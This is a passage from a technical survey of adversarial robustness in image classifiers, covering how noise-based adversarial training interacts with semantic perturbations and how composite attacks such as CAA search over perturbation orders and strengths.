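A grid search over rotations showed no harm from norm training. Tramèr and Boneh searched exhaustively over rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels, on 1,000 test images. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network scored 5.9%, and their norm-trained network scored about 9%, again worked out from the averages. On MNIST, both networks scored practically zero. The test could easily miss a moderate effect, because scores this low can't fall much further and the noise budget was half the usual one. Tramèr and Boneh also cite Engstrom and colleagues, who found that training against L-infinity noise reduces robustness to rotations and translations in some cases. Overall, the evidence of harm is much weaker for rotation than for brightness and contrast.

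The harm may arise partly because norm-trained networks are less accurate and less confident in general, but that can't fully explain it. Lower confidence would leave more of their correct answers with a narrow margin, so any change to the image could more easily make them wrong. The ImageNet results fit this explanation. The network from the faster training method had the lowest clean accuracy, 53.8%, and the brightness attack fooled it on 22.8% of the images it had classified correctly. But a CIFAR-10 network that Hsiung and colleagues trained on composed perturbations had a clean accuracy of only 82.3%, and the brightness attack succeeded on just 2.8% of its images.

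### Mutually exclusive perturbations

Tramèr and Boneh offer a deeper reason. They proved that, for some data, the features that withstand noise are exactly the ones that a small rotation or translation can disturb. Their data have two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, one strong feature x₀ and d weak features. With N(m, v) for a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, the model is

$$x_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(y,\, 1/\alpha^2), \qquad x_1,\dots,x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta,\, 1), \qquad \eta = \alpha/\sqrt{d}$$

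Suppose α is 2 and there are 10,000 weak features, so that η is 0.02. The strong feature averages +1 or −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and its sign gives the right label 97.7% of the time. A single weak feature is barely better than chance, but the sum of all 10,000 averages +200 or −200 with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is also right 97.7% of the time. A classifier can use either the strong feature or the weak ones and do equally well on clean data.

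Suppose an attacker can add L-infinity noise of up to 2η, or 0.04, and subtracts 0.04 from every weak feature of a positive example. The features' average falls from +0.02 to −0.02, their sum now averages −200, and a classifier that relies on the sum is right only 2.3% of the time. The strong feature moves by only 0.04 and its sign is still right about 97% of the time, so a classifier has to rely on it to withstand the noise.

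A spatial attacker exploits this reliance on the strong feature. Tramèr and Boneh arrange the features in a grid, like pixels, and let a small rotation or translation move the strong feature to any of N positions. For example, shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give 7 × 7 = 49 positions. The weak features are statistically alike, so shuffling them makes no difference. A classifier that uses the strong feature's usual position gets a weak feature instead and can do little better than chance. It could ignore all 49 positions and add up the remaining weak features, but then it would have no defence against noise.

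The theorem covers every possible classifier, including those that mix the two strategies. If R∞ is the error rate under the noise attack and R_RT the error rate under the spatial attack, then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(R_\infty + R_{RT}\right) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2} - O(1/\sqrt{N})$$

A classifier that always answers +1 has an error rate of one half under both attacks, so for large N no classifier can do much better on average than one that ignores the image. For two classes, Tramèr and Boneh call two perturbation types mutually exclusive if no classifier can have an average error rate below one half across them. Noise and rotation-translation nearly meet this definition, but fall short because of the last term. L-infinity and L1 noise meet it fully on a slightly different version of the data, where the strong feature is always exactly +1 or −1. An L1 budget of 2 is enough to flip that feature but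 far too small to shift thousands of weak ones.

The trade-off is less extreme on real images. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network on both noise and rotation-translation, and it kept 65.7% accuracy against an attacker who picks the worse of the two for each image. They would have expected up to 71.0% if the two types didn't conflict. The trade-off therefore lowers accuracy by about five points, and the two kinds of robustness clearly don't exclude each other. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that the data in their theoretical analysis are much simpler than real images. They suggest that networks pick up superficial statistics that share some properties with the weak features in those data.

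The theorem also does little to explain the results for brightness, where Hsiung and colleagues measured some of the largest increases. In the example above, the noise attacker subtracts the same amount from every weak feature, which is a slight darkening. A classifier that relies on the strong feature withstands this and much larger shifts. It is still right on about 95% of positive examples when everything is darkened by 0.2. Robustness to noise therefore carries over to brightness in this model, so norm-trained networks must be vulnerable to brightness changes for another reason.

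### Low and high frequencies

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) propose an explanation in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. Fourier analysis describes an image as a sum of waves. Low frequencies are broad, gradual variations, such as a bright sky above dark ground, and high frequencies are fine detail. Natural images consist mostly of low frequencies, while random noise contains all frequencies equally, so noise obscures the fine detail but barely affects the broad variations. Yin and colleagues argue that a network trained on noise learns to ignore high frequencies and rely more on low ones. It should then do better when something corrupts the detail and worse when something corrupts the broad variations.

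If this account is right, norm training should do the most harm under brightness and contrast attacks and the least under rotation. A brightness shift adds the same amount everywhere, so it has a frequency of zero. The contrast attack multiplies the image by a constant, so the change is a scaled copy of the image, which is mostly low-frequency. Rotation changes values mainly along edges, so it involves more fine detail. The results on CIFAR-10 match this prediction, and those on SVHN are similar. ImageNet fits less well, because the success rate of rotation increased there by about as much, in proportion, as that of brightness.

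Yin and colleagues tested the account by adding one wave at a time to CIFAR-10 images, each with an L2 norm of 4. The ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained one resisted high frequencies far better but did somewhat worse at the lowest. When they added random noise containing only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the adversarially trained one. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) credits Tsuzuku and Sato with similar findings in the same year. PGD perturbations for the ordinary network spread over all frequencies, while those for the adversarially trained network concentrate in the low ones.

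The most convincing test, which involves no adversarial training, shows that changing which frequencies a network can use is enough to change which corruptions it can handle. Yin and colleagues put a filter in front of an otherwise ordinary CIFAR-10 network to remove high frequencies from its input. Accuracy fell from 90.0% to 81.9% in fog and from 82.3% to 69.2% under reduced contrast, but rose from 56.8% to 87.7% under a blur that imitates frosted glass. On ImageNet, a filter that removed only a thin band of the lowest frequencies raised accuracy from 57.2% to 64.6% in fog and from 44.5% to 49.1% under reduced contrast.

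The results for adversarial training itself are more mixed. They come from CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. Each figure is an average over the five levels.

| | Clean | Brightness | Contrast | Fog | Glass blur | Shot noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3% | 94.9% | 82.3% | 90.0% | 56.8% | 67.7% |
| Adversarially trained | 87.3% | 87.1% | 77.0% | 72.6% | 80.2% | 82.8% |

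As predicted, fog reduced the ordinary network's accuracy by about 6 points from its clean accuracy and the adversarially trained network's by nearly 15. But brightness and contrast changes reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy by less than the ordinary one's, so its lower scores in those two columns reflect its lower clean accuracy. The harm may appear only with stronger changes. Yin and colleagues cite an earlier study by Ford and colleagues in which adversarial training reduced accuracy at the most severe contrast level from 85.66% to 55.29%.

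CIFAR-10-C is also a milder test than the attacks of Hsiung and colleagues, because it applies the same corruptions to every network, while an attacker searches for the setting that fools a given network on a given image. A network can handle most brightness levels and still be fooled by one. This may be why brightness looks harmless in the table above but not in the attack results.

Training a network on noise with the same mix of frequencies as a corruption doesn't always make it robust to that corruption. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, it became more robust to individual low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because most of the picture is in the low ones. *Improving robustness against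 common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) adds that this kind of noise destroys the natural statistics of the image.

A network can become more robust to low-frequency changes without becoming less robust to high-frequency ones. Yin and colleagues also tested AutoAugment, a training method that applies a varied mix of image transformations. Even after they removed its brightness and contrast changes, it raised accuracy to 95.3% under the contrast corruption and 94.6% in fog, and it improved on the ordinary network under most kinds of noise and blur. They didn't test whether that robustness holds against an attacker who searches for the worst semantic change.

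### When norm training helps

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, report a result that seems to contradict Hsiung and colleagues. They took a CIFAR-10 network already adversarially trained against L-infinity noise and trained it further on individual attacks, with three passes through the data for each. Before and after each round, they measured its robust accuracy under every attack in the set. This gave them a matrix of gains and losses, with a row for each training attack and a column for each test attack. The set includes L-infinity, L2 and L1 noise and eight attacks that Wang and colleagues class as semantic, including wood-grain patterns, elastic distortion, snow, fog, blur and JPEG compression.

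Training on noise improved robustness to most of the semantic attacks, but training on most of the semantic attacks reduced robustness to noise. The matrix is asymmetric even among the norms, since L-infinity training helped against L2 noise while L2 training hurt against L-infinity noise. Its entries sum to −0.355, a net loss of about 36 percentage points across the whole matrix. Individual entries are probably not very reliable. For example, training on the "pixel" attack reduced robustness to that same attack, which Wang and colleagues attribute to instability early in fine-tuning.

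Hsiung and colleagues compare networks trained against norm-bounded noise with ordinary ones. Wang and colleagues start from a network already trained against such noise and have no ordinary network for comparison, so their matrix shows only what a little more of this training adds. Training against norm-bounded noise could do harm overall even if the last few passes help.

The attacks also differ, since the matrix contains no rotation and no uniform shift of hue, saturation, brightness or contrast. Several of its attacks, such as the one based on JPEG compression, alter fine detail. According to the Fourier account, norm training should help against such changes. Yin and colleagues' CIFAR-10-C results are consistent with this, as adversarial training raised accuracy from 73.2% to 85.3% under pixelation and from 80.1% to 85.4% under JPEG compression.

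The choice of attack strength also affects what each study can detect. In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues adjusted most semantic attacks until the starting network kept between 20% and 60% robust accuracy, which left plenty of room for improvement. Hsiung and colleagues used fixed intervals for attack strength, and several of their single attacks fooled the ordinary CIFAR-10 network on less than 4% of images, so norm training could easily have made those results worse but could hardly have improved them.

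Both results can therefore be correct. Training on norm-bounded noise seems to help against semantic attacks that disturb fine detail and to hurt against some that change the whole image evenly. Hsiung and colleagues also found that training on semantic perturbations reduces robustness to noise somewhat, so the studies agree on that point.

### Rankings of robust models

If robustness to noise carried over even partly, the models that resist noise best should also tend to resist semantic attacks best. In *CARBEN*, Hsiung and colleagues ranked the top ten CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench's L-infinity leaderboard by their accuracy under AutoAttack and again under CAA, their composite attack. They then calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated rankings and −1 for reversed rankings. The correlation was 0.16 when CAA combined five semantic attacks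 and 0.38 when it also included L-infinity noise.

*CARBEN* concludes that evaluating models on norm-bounded noise alone is biased and incomplete. The conclusion is reasonable, but these correlations support it only weakly. With ten models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.65 to be significant at the usual 5% level. A rough 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.16 runs from −0.5 to 0.7, so the true relationship could range from a moderate reversal to fairly strong agreement. Including only the top ten models also tends to lower the correlation, because models with similar scores easily swap ranks. Agreement might be much stronger if the comparison included weak and middling models.

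It is also somewhat unclear what the lower figure measures. *CARBEN* gives 0.16 as the correlation between AutoAttack and the semantic attacks. In *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, Hsiung and colleagues give it as the correlation between CAA with a random order and CAA with an optimised order, and report correlations of 0.36 and 0.38 between these two and AutoAttack. The *CARBEN* version is more plausible, since two versions of the same attack should rank models similarly.

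Models on the *CARBEN* leaderboard can rank differently under AutoAttack and under semantic attacks. Of two CIFAR-10 models from the same paper on training with generated images, the larger scores higher under AutoAttack (66.10% versus 56.85%) but lower under the semantic attacks (17.37% versus 22.21%). RobustBench already had more than 120 models when *CARBEN* appeared, so a much more precise estimate of the correlation between the two scores would mainly require computing time.

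## Composing perturbations and finding the worst order

An attacker who combines several semantic perturbations on one image must choose their order as well as the strength of each. Suppose a pixel has a value of 0.5, the brightness offset is 0.2 and the contrast factor is 1.3. Brightening first gives (0.5 + 0.2) × 1.3 = 0.91, while applying contrast first gives 0.5 × 1.3 + 0.2 = 0.85. The results differ by about 15 levels on the 0–255 scale, about twice the usual L-infinity budget.

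Order also affects the size of the noise. Noise of 8/255 that the attacker adds last stays within its budget. If a contrast factor of 1.3 follows, the noise grows to 10.4/255 and exceeds the original 8/255 limit. A later rotation tends to weaken the noise because it blends neighbouring pixels, so a change of +8 next to a change of −8 partly cancels out.

Five perturbations can be applied in 120 different orders, and six in 720. With ten gradient steps per perturbation, trying all 720 orders would take 43,200 gradient computations per image. Hsiung and colleagues' composite adversarial attack (CAA) therefore searches for a damaging order.

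### Which orders give different pictures

Without clipping, the 24 orders of the four colour attacks give only two different results, because order matters only between brightness and contrast. The hue attack changes only a pixel's hue. The saturation attack scales the gap between the pixel's largest and smallest colour values. Contrast scales both that gap and the largest value, while brightness shifts the largest value and keeps the gap. For example, the orange pixel from earlier (0.80, 0.40, 0.20), brightened by 0.2 and saturated by 1.3, becomes (1.00, 0.48, 0.22) in either order.

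Even with brightness and contrast, an attacker can usually get the same image in either order by adjusting the strengths. Brightening by 0.1 and then multiplying by 1.3 is the same as multiplying by 1.3 and then brightening by 0.13. The order matters only near the ends of the allowed intervals. For example, brightening by 0.2 before multiplying by 1.3 is the same as brightening by 0.26 afterward, which the brightness interval does not allow.

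Clipping also makes the order matter in very dark or bright pictures. Multiplying by 0.7 and then subtracting 0.2 turns every value below about 0.29 black, but subtracting first blackens only values below 0.2. If the software fills the corners left empty by rotation with black, brightening turns them grey only if it comes after the rotation. The order of rotation and the hue or saturation attack also slightly changes the result along edges where two colours blend.

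We should therefore expect order to matter a good deal when noise is part of the sequence and much less when it isn't.

### How the attack works

With π for the order, so that π(1) is the perturbation that comes first, the attacker wants to solve

$$\max_{\pi,\,\delta}\; L\Big(F\big(A_{\pi(n)}(\cdots A_{\pi(1)}(x;\delta_{\pi(1)})\cdots;\delta_{\pi(n)})\big),\,y\Big)$$

where each strength δ must stay in its own interval. The pseudocode that Hsiung and colleagues give for CAA goes as follows.

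1. Choose a starting strength for each perturbation and a starting order.
2. Apply the first perturbation and tune its strength with Comp-PGD, the gradient search described earlier, for up to ten steps.
3. Keep the result and tune the second perturbation on top of it, then the third, and so on.
4. Stop as soon as the classifier makes a mistake, even if some perturbations are still unused.
5. If the classifier is still right at the end of the sequence, choose a new order and start another round. The limit is five rounds.

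Because the attack stops early, an image it returns may contain only one or two of the allowed changes. Hsiung and colleagues found that attack success drops by about 2 points without the early stop. Presumably a later perturbation sometimes undoes the mistake an earlier one caused.

The search is greedy, so when it tunes an image's hue, it accounts for the changes already made but not for later ones. It could easily miss a hue that does little damage to the upright image but might do a lot after a rotation.

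### Turning the order into something with a gradient

An order is a discrete choice, so it has no gradient. Hsiung and colleagues replace it with a table of weights, the scheduling matrix Z, whose entry z_ij is the weight of perturbation type j at position i in the sequence. Every row and every column adds up to 1, which makes the matrix doubly stochastic. A definite order is the special case with a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere.

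To find out how the loss depends on these weights, the attack builds a surrogate image. At each position it applies all the perturbations separately to the current image and averages the results by weight:

$$x^{i}_{\text{surr}} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} z_{ij}\, A_j\big(x^{i-1}_{\text{surr}};\,\delta_j\big), \qquad x^0_{\text{surr}} = x$$

The surrogate only guides the choice of order, and the attacker never submits it. The attack computes the gradient of its loss with respect to each weight and updates the matrix:

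$$Z^{t} = S\Big(\exp\big(Z^{t-1} + \partial L / \partial Z^{t-1}\big)\Big)$$

The exponential makes every entry positive. S is Sinkhorn normalisation, which divides each row by its sum, then each column by its sum, and repeats. After 20 repetitions, each row and column again adds up to 1, or very nearly.

The last step turns the weights back into an order, and here the paper gives two different rules. The text names the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for matching positions to perturbations one to one so that the total weight is as high as possible. The equation and the pseudocode simply take the largest entry in each row. The two rules can disagree, as in this matrix:

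| | Hue | Rotation | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Position 2 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Position 3 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

Taking the largest entry in each row would use hue twice and leave out rotation, so finding a valid order requires something like the Hungarian algorithm. Here it gives hue, rotation, noise, with a total weight of 1.40. Chen, Chung and colleagues (2026) include the Hungarian step in the claims of their patent on the method, *Composite adversarial attack model training for neural networks*.

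### A two-attack example

We can compute one update by hand using the pixel from the start of this section. Suppose the loss equals the pixel's final value, so the attacker wants the pixel as bright as possible. The perturbations are brightness (+0.2) and contrast (× 1.3), and all four weights start at 0.5.

At the first position, brightness would give 0.70 and contrast 0.65, which average to 0.675. At the second, brightness would turn 0.675 into 0.875 and contrast would turn it into 0.8775. The surrogate's final value is their average, about 0.876.

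The gradient for a weight in the second row is the value its perturbation would produce there, 0.875 or 0.8775. For the first row, the values 0.70 and 0.65 still pass through the second position, which multiplies the difference between them by 1.15, the average of 1 (brightness) and 1.3 (contrast).

| | Brightness | Contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, position 1 | 0.805 | 0.7475 |
| Gradient, position 2 | 0.875 | 0.8775 |
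| After adding 0.5 and taking the exponential, position 1 | 3.69 | 3.48 |
| After adding 0.5 and taking the exponential, position 2 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| After Sinkhorn normalisation, position 1 | 0.5075 | 0.4925 |
| After Sinkhorn normalisation, position 2 | 0.4925 | 0.5075 |

The weights now slightly favour brightness first, the better order for the attacker, since it gives 0.91 instead of 0.85. A steeper loss would have moved the weights further.

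The example also shows a weakness of the surrogate. Its value of 0.876 is the average of four sequences, two of which are illegal because they use the same perturbation twice. With six perturbations at equal weights, there are 6⁶ = 46,656 sequences, and only 720 of them (1.5%) use each perturbation once. The surrogate is an exact average only for linear changes such as brightness and contrast, but other changes behave in roughly the same way. At the start, the gradient therefore mostly reflects images that the attacker couldn't make. If one of the perturbations is a rotation, the surrogate also blends rotated and unrotated copies of the image, like a double exposure.

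The update rule also quickly discounts earlier gradients, so the chosen order depends heavily on the most recent one. If the matrix for two perturbations puts all its weight on one order and the next gradient is zero, the update lowers that weight from 1 to 0.73. Two more updates with zero gradients would lower it to 0.56. The scheduler could still work, but these properties make the comparison with a random order important.

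### Optimised against random order

The table shows robust accuracy when CAA shuffles the order of the perturbations at random and when it optimises it. The "semantic" attack uses the five semantic perturbations, and the "full" attack adds L-infinity noise.

| Network | Semantic, random | Semantic, optimised | Full, random | Full, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, ordinary | 59.7% | 44.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
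| CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, Mądry | 31.5% | 21.3% | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 WideResNet-34, TRADES | 16.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% | 1.5% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, ordinary | 31.2% | 20.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, Mądry | 14.0% | 9.0% | 7.1% | 2.8% |
| SVHN WideResNet-34, ordinary | 78.5% | 68.7% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

Hsiung and colleagues report that the learned order raises attack success by an average of 9 points on CIFAR-10 and 7 on ImageNet. They also ran the full attack on CIFAR-10 ten times from different starting points, and the learned order was stronger for every model, with p-values below 0.001.

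Its cause is less certain. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network loses 15.5 points to the optimised order even with no noise in the sequence, although most orders of the semantic perturbations give nearly identical pictures. Order could still affect the greedy tuning, because it determines what the picture looks like when the search sets each perturbation's strength. Or the optimised attack may search longer. In the pseudocode, both versions get the same number of rounds, and the random one draws a new order each round. But the text describes the limit of five rounds as a setting for order scheduling, so the random version may have had fewer.

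*Multi-objective Evolutionary Search of Variable-length Composite Semantic Perturbations* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2023) compares fixed and scheduled orders for the attack of Hsiung and colleagues on a CIFAR-10 network. Scheduling cut robust accuracy from 43.3% to 20.6% but increased the running time from 51 to 381 seconds. A fair test would give the random version the same number of gradient computations and keep its best result for each image.

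### Noise first or noise last

A cleaner test of order uses only two perturbations, one semantic and one L-infinity noise. Hsiung and colleagues ran it on ImageNet in both orders. These are the attack success rates on the network of Mądry and colleagues:

| Semantic perturbation | Noise first | Noise last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | 64.6% | 72.3% | 7.7 |
| Saturation | 49.1% | 52.4% | 3.3 |
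| Rotation | 52.5% | 60.6% | 8.0 |
| Brightness | 50.9% | 56.5% | 5.7 |
| Contrast | 48.8% | 58.2% | 9.4 |

Some differences are off by 0.1 because of rounding. Noise does more damage when it comes last, whatever the other perturbation. A second norm-trained network showed the same pattern, with gaps of 2.6 to 7.4 points.

Brightness and noise are both additions, so apart from clipping, the two orders can produce exactly the same pictures, and a perfect search would succeed equally often with either. Most of the 5.7 points in the brightness row must therefore come from the greedy search. When noise comes first, the search has to fix it before choosing the brightness, whereas when noise comes last, the search can fit thousands of noise values to the picture with its brightness already set.

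An attacker who can lower the contrast has a reason to add noise last. The noise budget on ImageNet is 4/255. If the attacker first multiplies the pixel values by 0.7 and then adds the full noise, the noise is as strong relative to the picture as 5.7/255 would have been on the original. If the attacker added the noise first, the contrast change would shrink it along with the picture.

In longer sequences, moving the noise can also change the prediction. In an example from Hsiung and colleagues, a norm-trained network classifies a photograph of a warplane correctly when noise comes first, before the five semantic perturbations, but misclassifies it when noise comes fourth, after hue, saturation and rotation. Their *CARBEN* website lets visitors rearrange the perturbations on sample images like this one and see how the prediction changes.

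### Tuning strengths together and searching a grid

An alternative to the greedy search is to keep the order fixed and adjust all the strengths at every step, which Hsiung and colleagues call Ensemble-PGD. In their tests on CIFAR-10, it was much weaker than CAA, even though it should be able to find perturbations that only work in combination. With five semantic perturbations, Ensemble-PGD fooled the ordinary ResNet-50 on 30.9% of the images the network had classified correctly, compared with 53.6% for CAA. For the TRADES network, the rates were 58.3% and 90.5%.

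Hsiung and colleagues suggest that joint tuning is harder because it sets more variables at once. The number of steps may also matter. Ten joint steps need ten gradient computations, while ten steps on each of five perturbations need fifty, and Hsiung and colleagues don't report giving both attacks the same number of computations. CAA also checks the classifier after every partial sequence, so it has more chances to find a misclassification.

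Noise alone fools the ordinary network on 100% of images, but the joint search, Ensemble-PGD, fooled it on only 91.5%, even though it could also use all five semantic perturbations. The lower rate can only come from a failure of the search.

A grid search over all the strengths in one fixed order was also weaker than CAA in their tests, and it quickly becomes impractical. With K values for each of N perturbations, a grid needs K^N runs of the classifier. CAA needs about N × T × R runs, where T is the number of steps and R the number of restarts, which comes to 250 for five perturbations, ten steps and five restarts. A grid with only four values for each of the five perturbations needs 1,024 runs, and covering every order would multiply this by 120.

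### From one perturbation to six

On ImageNet, Hsiung and colleagues added perturbations to the attack one at a time and measured robust accuracy. Fast-AT is a faster version of adversarial training against L-infinity noise.

| Perturbations in the attack | Ordinary | Fast-AT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 53.8% |
| Hue | 50.9% | 27.8% |
| + saturation | 45.8% | 23.9% |
| + rotation | 33.4% | 12.7% |
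| + brightness | 25.8% | 7.0% |
| + contrast | 21.1% | 3.6% |
| + L-infinity noise | 0.0% | 1.0% |

The 21.1% and the 20.6% reported earlier are for the same network under the same kind of attack, and the difference is within the variation between runs. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network falls from 62.4% to 38.1% under hue changes alone, 14.4% under four perturbations, 9.0% under five and 2.8% when noise is added.

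Each semantic perturbation applied after hue does two to three times as much damage to the ordinary network as it does alone. Contrast by itself fools the network on 5.9% of the images it otherwise classifies correctly. As the fifth perturbation, it fools the network on 18% of the images still classified correctly at that point. The contrast attack mostly makes the picture lighter or darker, as brightness already does, and together they can lighten or darken it far more than either could alone.

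The choice of perturbations matters as well as their number, though no single set is worst for every network and dataset. Hsiung and colleagues tested three sets of three perturbations on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. Hue, saturation and noise left 30.8% robust accuracy, and replacing saturation with rotation lowered this to 18.8%. Brightness, contrast and noise left 19.1%. On ImageNet, with the same kind of network, brightness, contrast and noise was the mildest set, leaving 16.2%, while hue, rotation and noise left 9.2%.

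### Comparison with independent attacks

Robust accuracy would fall as an attacker gains options even if the perturbations never reinforced each other, because each would fool some images that the others do not. Independence gives a rough yardstick for this effect. Suppose that being fooled by one perturbation tells us nothing about being fooled by another. We can then multiply the shares of images that survive each single attack. For the ImageNet network of Mądry and colleagues, the single-attack results in the previous section give

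$$0.624 \times 0.601 \times 0.933 \times 0.801 \times 0.854 \times 0.892 \approx 0.21$$

The first factor is clean accuracy, and the others are the shares of images that stay correctly classified under the hue, saturation, rotation, brightness and contrast attacks. The predicted robust accuracy is 21%, but Hsiung and colleagues measured 9.0%. The table repeats the calculation for other networks and compares the success rate of the composed attack with the sum of the success rates of the five single attacks.

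| Network | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Sum of single success rates | Composed success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, ordinary | 70% | 44.2% | 28.7% | 53.6% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, Mądry | 50% | 21.3% | 51.3% | 75.5% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, ordinary | 36% | 20.6% | 66.8% | 72.9% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, Mądry | 21% | 9.0% | 91.9% | 85.6% |
| SVHN WideResNet-34, ordinary | 82% | 68.7% | 14.5% | 28.0% |
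| SVHN WideResNet-34, TRADES | 60% | 34.7% | 38.2% | 61.6% |

Measured accuracy is well below the prediction in every row. The prediction assumes that the perturbations act independently, which is probably too pessimistic, if anything, because images near a decision boundary tend to be vulnerable to several perturbations at once. This overlap would leave more images correctly classified than the product of the individual accuracies implies.

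The sums give a stronger argument because they don't assume independence. If an attacker could use only one of the five single attacks on each image, the success rate could not exceed the sum of the five separate rates, even if each attack fooled different images. The composed attack exceeds that sum in five of the six rows. Of the images that the ordinary CIFAR-10 network first classified correctly, at least a quarter were misclassified under the composed attack but not under any of the five attacks applied separately in the tests.

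But the composed attack also uses many more search steps. The commands that Hsiung and colleagues published with their code run each single semantic attack with ten steps and a fixed order. The composed attack with an optimised order can take ten steps on each of five perturbations in each of five rounds, or 250 in all. Some images that survived a single attack might have fallen to the same perturbation with a better search. This is especially likely for hue, which Comp-PGD searches in very large steps. So both comparisons are only rough measures, and they overstate how much the perturbations reinforce each other.

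### Genetic and evolutionary searches

Other groups have searched for the sequence itself. *Composite Adversarial Attacks*, by Mao and colleagues (2021), uses the same name and abbreviation for a rather different method, which builds sequences of attack algorithms instead of kinds of image change. Each algorithm starts from the altered image the previous one produced, so a later one can continue where an earlier one got stuck.

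Mao and colleagues build sequences of attacks from a pool of 32 algorithms using NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm for problems with two goals, here attack strength and low complexity. It combines and mutates a population of sequences and favours those that no other sequence beats on both goals. They report that the resulting attacks outperform ten leading attacks on eleven defences and run six times faster than AutoAttack.

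Hsiung and colleagues object that the method of Mao and colleagues searches within one kind of threat model at a time, such as L2 noise, L-infinity noise or corruptions, so it doesn't cover attacks that combine them on one image. Their work first appeared as a workshop paper, *Generalizing Adversarial Training to Composite Semantic Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsiung and colleagues).

Sun and colleagues apply NSGA-II to the five semantic perturbations and allow repeats within a sequence. To keep the total change similar, they divide a repeated perturbation's interval among its uses, so two rotations may each turn the image by up to 5 degrees. They minimize both robust accuracy and the L2 distance from the original image. They keep a population of 20 sequences of up to eight perturbations and evolve it for 20 generations. In each generation, they also try to improve one of the best sequences by changing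 one entry at a time.

For CIFAR-10, they searched on one ordinary network, VGG19, and chose the sequence rotation, saturation, hue, saturation, contrast, rotation, brightness. They then used this sequence on other networks without searching again. On a ResNet-18, robust accuracy was 33.6% under this sequence, compared with 51.6% under the fixed-order attack of Hsiung and colleagues. When both attacks used order scheduling, robust accuracy was 15.7% under the longer sequence and 27.6% under Hsiung's attack, and the longer sequence was also about a fifth faster.

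Sun and colleagues ran CAA below full strength in their comparison, allowing it two steps per perturbation, while Hsiung and colleagues used ten. CAA took ten steps in total, and Sun and colleagues' own attack, with one step per entry, took seven per pass. The comparison is a fair test of efficiency but gives little evidence about which attack is strongest when time is plentiful.

Sun and colleagues think that longer sequences work mainly because each repeated perturbation gets a new random starting value, which helps the search escape poor local peaks. They tested this and found a small effect. On one defended network, a single rotation succeeded on 8.3% of images and three smaller ones on 9.7%.

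Sun and colleagues also raise a second explanation, that the longer sequences have slightly more freedom. Each repeated change acts on an already altered picture, so dividing the interval doesn't strictly keep the total within the original limits. For example, halving the saturation interval to 0.85–1.15 would allow two changes of 1.15, which multiply to 1.32, just over the original limit of 1.3. They point out that their altered images are usually closer to the originals in L2 distance, but this doesn't show that the images stay within the same threat model.

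Another of their experiments measures the effects of order and length separately. On an ImageNet network trained with fast adversarial training, random search over orders of the five perturbations found one with 25.8% attack success. Improving that order one entry at a time raised success to 32.1%. When eight perturbations were allowed, success rose to 43.6% with random search and 55.0% with entry-by-entry improvement. Improving the order of five perturbations therefore added about 6 points, while allowing eight added about 18 to 23.

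Tramèr and Boneh's mixed attacks split one budget between two types of perturbation. Order doesn't matter for two kinds of norm-bounded noise, because adding them in either order gives the same image. Hsiung and colleagues note that Tramèr and Boneh didn't search over orders.

### Why the scores are upper bounds

Any attack that stays within its limits gives only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because the search may miss changes that would fool the classifier. Composing perturbations gives the search more ways to miss them. CAA tries at most five of the 120 or 720 orders. Sun and colleagues say the order adapts to a batch of images, which would mean a single image may never get its own worst order. Within each order, the greedy tuning can produce strengths that don't suit the later steps, as the test with brightness and noise showed.

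The noise component is also weaker than it could be, because Hsiung and colleagues save time by using ordinary PGD instead of AutoAttack in composed attacks. On the ImageNet network of Mądry and colleagues, PGD alone fools 46.3% of the correctly classified images and AutoAttack 53.6%. A full attack built on AutoAttack would very likely lower robust accuracy further, at least for networks where it is still above zero.

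The looseness of the bound can also depend on the network. Sun and colleagues found that their longer sequences improved on CAA's success rate only slightly for the ImageNet network with fast adversarial training, but by about 15 to 20 percentage points for one trained on composed perturbations. A defence can look stronger than it is when its designers test it with the attack they used in training. A safer test would run several different searches on every image and count the image as robust only if none of them fools the classifier, as AutoAttack does for norm-bounded noise.

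## Adversarial training on composed perturbations

If a network fails on composed perturbations, the obvious remedy is to train it on them. Hsiung and colleagues call their version generalized adversarial training (GAT). It keeps the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues but replaces the noise attack with composed perturbations. With Ω for the set of perturbations, E for their intervals, and B(x; Ω; E) for all the images that an attacker can make from x by combining them, the aim is

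$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{x_{\text{adv}} \in B(x;\Omega;E)} L(F(x_{\text{adv}}), y) \Big]$$

Ω contains all six perturbations of the full attack: hue, saturation, rotation, brightness, contrast and L-infinity noise.

### One training step

On CIFAR-10, each update of the weights goes as follows.

1. Take a batch of 2,048 training images and their labels.
2. Choose one order of the six perturbations for the whole batch. The GAT-f version picks it at random, and GAT-fs computes it with CAA's scheduling matrix.
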